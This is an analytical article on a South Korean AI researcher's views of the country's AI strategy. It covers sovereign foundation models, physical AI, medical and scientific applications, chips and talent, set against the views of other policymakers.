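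Asia Economy reported that the committee's agenda in January 2023 also included a plan to spread the use of AI. But from 2024, AI had its own presidential committees. In September 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the current one, said government and companies must become "one team", according to Financial News' *Government and Companies Must Become One Team* (2026).

Yoon spoke of one organisation for data and AI, but governments since 2024 have kept the two separate. In December 2025 the National Data Office, which grew out of the national statistics agency, announced plans for a new framework law and a National Data Committee to oversee data policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Data Office*.

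## How does he think South Korea can compete in AI models and chips?

Yoon thinks South Korea should apply AI in fields where the country is already strong, above all manufacturing, because the United States and China lead in large general-purpose models. He has left open whether South Korea should also build such models. He set out this view on 11 September 2025, at a symposium that Seoul National University held with OpenAI.

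"Korea is not just a consumer of AI, but an enabler and innovator," he said in English, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Future of AI*. He called the country a "full-stack powerhouse", meaning it is strong at many levels, from memory chips to finished products. His examples were chips, manufacturing, robotics, shipbuilding, health care and popular culture.

He had given similar advice before ChatGPT existed. At his committee's policy conference on 27 November 2020, the ambassadors of Colombia, France and the Netherlands described their countries' strategies. He then said South Korea needed to "integrate AI into Korea's competitive sectors", as translated in *AI Will Determine the Fate of Nations* (Jo, 2020).

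Some of his evidence in 2025 was more about industry in general than AI. He noted that South Korea has more industrial robots per worker than any other country. That gives developers many places to test AI and collect data, but manufacturers can still buy the AI for their robots from abroad. His health care example, a full check-up in two hours, shows that hospitals are efficient.

### The case for and against a Korean model

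Yoon called the push for sovereign AI "both exciting and controversial". He listed strategic independence, a better fit with Korean culture, and control over the country's data as arguments for it. He also said "some people" suggest that South Korea, which already exports tanks and missiles, could sell AI for military intelligence alongside them and create a Korean version of Palantir, the American data analysis company. He added that success might open a way to export sovereign AI.

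He then gave three objections to building a Korean model. It might duplicate work done elsewhere when existing models would do. It might fail, as most would-be rivals to Microsoft Windows had. And South Korea was putting fewer resources into its project than the United States and China were into theirs, which matters because of the scaling law.

Yoon summarised the scaling law as performance being "often proportional to the resources you put in", but the relationship is less direct. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used for training. A team with ten times its rival's computing power would therefore have a loss only about 11 percent lower. Small differences in loss can still decide whether a model manages a hard task, and each further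 improvement takes more computing power than the last.

He also understated the gap when he called South Korea's resources "at least a bit smaller". Herald Business puts public funding for the winners of the foundation model project at more than 200 billion won (about $140 million). The largest American technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure.

Yoon concluded that it was "still not clear which side will be correct". "We are trying hard, but it's a challenge, I guess," he said of building a competitive model. The transcript has no mention of his place in SK Telecom's consortium, which the government had selected the month before. His willingness to air the objections is some evidence of candor, since he had a professional interest in the project. But his host sells models that a Korean one would compete with, so arguing there for replacing them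 would also have been awkward.

### What the foundation model project has produced

The consortium's results are the best test so far of those objections. According to SK Telecom's *SKT 컨소시엄, 산학 전문가 연합으로 최고 수준 독자 AI 모델 도전* (2025), Yoon's laboratory is one of several university groups doing the consortium's core research. The results belong to the whole consortium, which also includes the game company Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions.

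The SK Telecom consortium's first model, A.X K1, came out in December 2025 with 519 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Entrepreneur's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* reports that it scored 9.2 out of 10 on a benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, tying for first among the original five teams. The government dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI after this round, leaving three. Four teams were to compete in the second phase, according to SK Telecom's announcement of the same title, so the government must have planned to admit a newcomer.

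The consortium released A.X K2, with 688 billion parameters, in July 2026. *SKT's A.X K2 Outperforms Chinese Models in Math and Korean* (Yun, 2026) reports that the model performs about as well in benchmark tests as Qwen and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese families of open models, and does especially well in mathematics and Korean reading comprehension. This is strong evidence against the claim that a Korean team could not build a competitive model. The project's own 95 percent target is harder to meet because the comparison includes the best closed American models.

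The result also strengthens the objection about duplication. Anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek and run it on their own computers, so a Korean company that only wants a capable model gains little from a domestic one of similar quality. A domestic model is more useful to those who cannot trust a Chinese model or who might lose access to an American one.

The armed forces are the clearest case. In May 2026 the defence ministry agreed to develop a specialised military model using SK Telecom's work on the project, Digital Today reported. The agreement brings the military use that Yoon mentioned closer, though it covers South Korea's own forces, not exports. Yun (2026) reports in *SKT, 6880억 변수 초거대 AI 'A.X K2' 공개* that other planned users of A.X K2 include the steelmaker KG Dongbu Steel and the drug company SK Biopharmaceuticals. If such companies come to depend on it, the choice between building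 models and applying them will be less stark than the public argument suggests.

### Domestic models or applied AI?

At his first press conference as vice chair of President Lee's AI committee, on 31 August 2026, Ha Jung-woo argued that South Korea had to keep the ability to make frontier models, whether through the present project or another. The United States had imposed an export control in June on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and Ha warned that such controls could return at any time. He argued that countries cut off from the best models could fall behind those that still had them, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*.

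Yoon had listed strategic independence as an advantage nine months before the June control, without giving an example. The control makes his point much harder to dismiss. But a domestic model protects the country only if it can do what the model it replaces did. A model as good as the best open ones would keep most services running but would not make up for losing a much stronger closed model in, say, cyber defence.

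Ha wanted to review whether the project was still true to its purpose and still viable, and was open to replacing it with a new frontier programme. Critics were asking whether the government was evaluating the models properly, who would use the winning models, and whether those models could compete with the world's best. Ha had previously led AI research at Naver Cloud, one of the companies the government eliminated in the first round.

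Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition member of parliament and former software entrepreneur, has different priorities. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), he said that South Korea was so far behind the United States and China in talent and capital that competing in the same field was "realistically impossible". He wants the country to keep core AI skills but build on open and foreign models in manufacturing, health care and physical AI, and to train AI on its historical and cultural records.

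Ahn also uses the comparison with operating systems, but draws an encouraging lesson from it. He said South Korea never made its own DOS or Windows, yet its companies built successful products on them, including the Hangul word processor, Ahn's own V3 antivirus program and the web portal Naver.

The comparison with Windows is imperfect. Windows was hard to displace because people's programs would not run on anything else, whereas a company can often switch its software from one language model to another with modest changes. A late Korean entrant therefore has a better chance than a new operating system had, but its customers can leave just as easily. A firm that builds on foreign models can also protect itself by keeping a second supplier. Ahn's plan is weakest where no foreign supplier is acceptable, as in defence.

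Yoon's view on what to do with AI is close to Ahn's. He told the symposium that with the United States and China leading in large models, it was crucial to find "a differentiated field". He did not say that South Korea should stop building its own models, and he did not say how to divide money between those models and a differentiated field.

### Physical AI and the skills of retiring workers

Yoon had in mind physical AI, which he defined broadly as AI that works in the real world. It includes humanoid robots, world models that predict how physical surroundings will change, and vision-language-action models that turn images and instructions into movement. He said sovereign AI is about who controls knowledge, while physical AI is about how intelligence is "embodied in the world".

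He said AI needed two things before it could do much of the work in factories, one of which was dexterity. No robot could yet perform complex surgery or play the guitar with a human's flair, and mechanical engineers expected hands that skilled to take some time. Better language models won't be enough, because the motors and joints also have to improve.

The other was tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people cannot easily put into words. Yoon quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line that "we know more than we can tell" and argued that South Korea must capture what its skilled workers know before they retire. Suppose an experienced welder slows down when the sound of the arc changes but cannot explain the rule. Engineers could record the sound, the movement of the torch and the quality of each weld, then train a model to make the same adjustment.

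Yoon said tacit knowledge mattered because it answered the question "why?", but recordings of this kind mainly capture how the welder responds. A model could learn to copy her adjustment without learning the reason for it, and then fail with an unfamiliar metal. Collecting the reasons as well would take interviews and experiments. His laboratory was working on the problem with companies, and he said, without giving figures or naming the companies, that some of its systems were already raising productivity and cutting costs on production floors.

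The argument for moving early, ahead of the wider race, is persuasive. 김 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 이지형 AI대학원협의회장 "AI 강국, 현장 경험 갖춘 인재가 만든다"* reports that Lee Ji-hyung, who heads the association of South Korea's AI graduate schools, argued in November 2026 that know-how from using AI in factories becomes an asset that others find hard to match. Unlike public text, records of how a Korean shipyard works are not available to every AI developer. This advantage is stronger against the United States than against China, which also has a vast manufacturing base.

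The government has moved in the direction Yoon favoured. In August 2026 a senior official said South Korea aimed to lead the world in physical AI, Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea can't afford to fall behind in shift to physical AI*. The official said the country was also developing a manufacturing "data flywheel", in which AI in use generates better data for training the next version. In June the science ministry had relaunched its Physical AI Alliance of companies and researchers, Digital Today reported. The alliance spent its first term largely on discussion and was now to focus on national projects and trials.

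But physical AI raises the question of domestic models again. Jang Young-jae, a professor at KAIST, warned that Nvidia, the American chip company, was building its own physical AI ecosystem to lock users in. The government has responded with a project to build a Korean world model and a Korean robot foundation model. Ten institutions, including Seoul National University, plan to spend 34 billion won on it over two years, according to SBS's *Jensen Huang Departs After 'AI Alliance' Talks*. That is a small sum for two foundation models, so Yoon's third objection to sovereign AI, the lack of resources, applies here too.

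Yoon's university also stands to benefit from the policy. Earlier at the symposium, member of parliament Choi Hyung-du said the state would invest about 1 trillion won in physical AI over the coming years and that more than a tenth would go to research teams at Seoul National University.

### Medicine and scientific research

Yoon counted health care among South Korea's strengths but said less about how AI should change medicine. His examples came from laboratory science. His group had developed an early method of using AI to design "genetic scissors", the tools biologists use to cut DNA, and another method that predicted the properties of materials more than a thousand times faster than existing approaches. These examples show what specialised models can do without a frontier laboratory's computing budget, but not whether South Korea can build a competitive medical AI industry.

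The government plans to support this kind of work with specialised foundation models for biotechnology, materials and health care, and an AI platform for emergency medicine, according to Financial News' *Supporting South Korea’s Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026). These plans fit both Ahn's and Yoon's priorities.

### Chips, computing power and talent

In his known remarks on chips, Yoon does little more than name memory as a national strength. Samsung and SK hynix make the fast memory that AI processors need, so South Korean memory is in almost every large AI system, including those of the country's competitors. It was the science minister, Choi Ki-young, who promised "bold investment in AI semiconductors" at the 2020 conference. Yoon has made no traceable statement on how South Korea should develop its own AI processors or deal with American export controls.

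His consortium has a Korean processor, made by Rebellions. SK Telecom planned to run its AI services efficiently on Rebellions' chips, but described the newest one as designed for inference, which means running a finished model. Training large models still depends mostly on Nvidia's GPUs, so a model that South Korea builds itself is not fully independent of the United States.

Yoon mentioned computing power only when discussing his own research. His laboratory generated speech and images with AI but did little with video because it did not have enough GPUs. In *South Korea's 260,000 GPUs and vision for AI hub*, Kim describes a later deal with Nvidia that increases the national supply from roughly 65,000 GPUs to more than 300,000. Most of the new chips are for large companies, so the deal may not ease the shortage at a university laboratory.

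He also proposed no budget or method of funding, although he said South Korea was "still hungry for new growth engines". The government has since put state-backed finance behind its chipmakers. At an industry conference in March 2026, the head of the financial regulator said AI needed large early investment and patient capital, and promised 50 trillion won from the National Growth Fund, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC and MSIT hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry* (2026).

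Yoon said South Korea's graduate students were the answer to its desire for growth. "It's you," he told those in the audience, after joking that he had been foolish to finish his doctorate at Stanford instead of joining a startup. He did not say how South Korea could keep them. Ahn thinks the country now loses more talent than it attracts, and wants looser rules so that professors can also work as company executives or start businesses. The government's measures include more places for specialised AI researchers and a new visa route, K-STAR.
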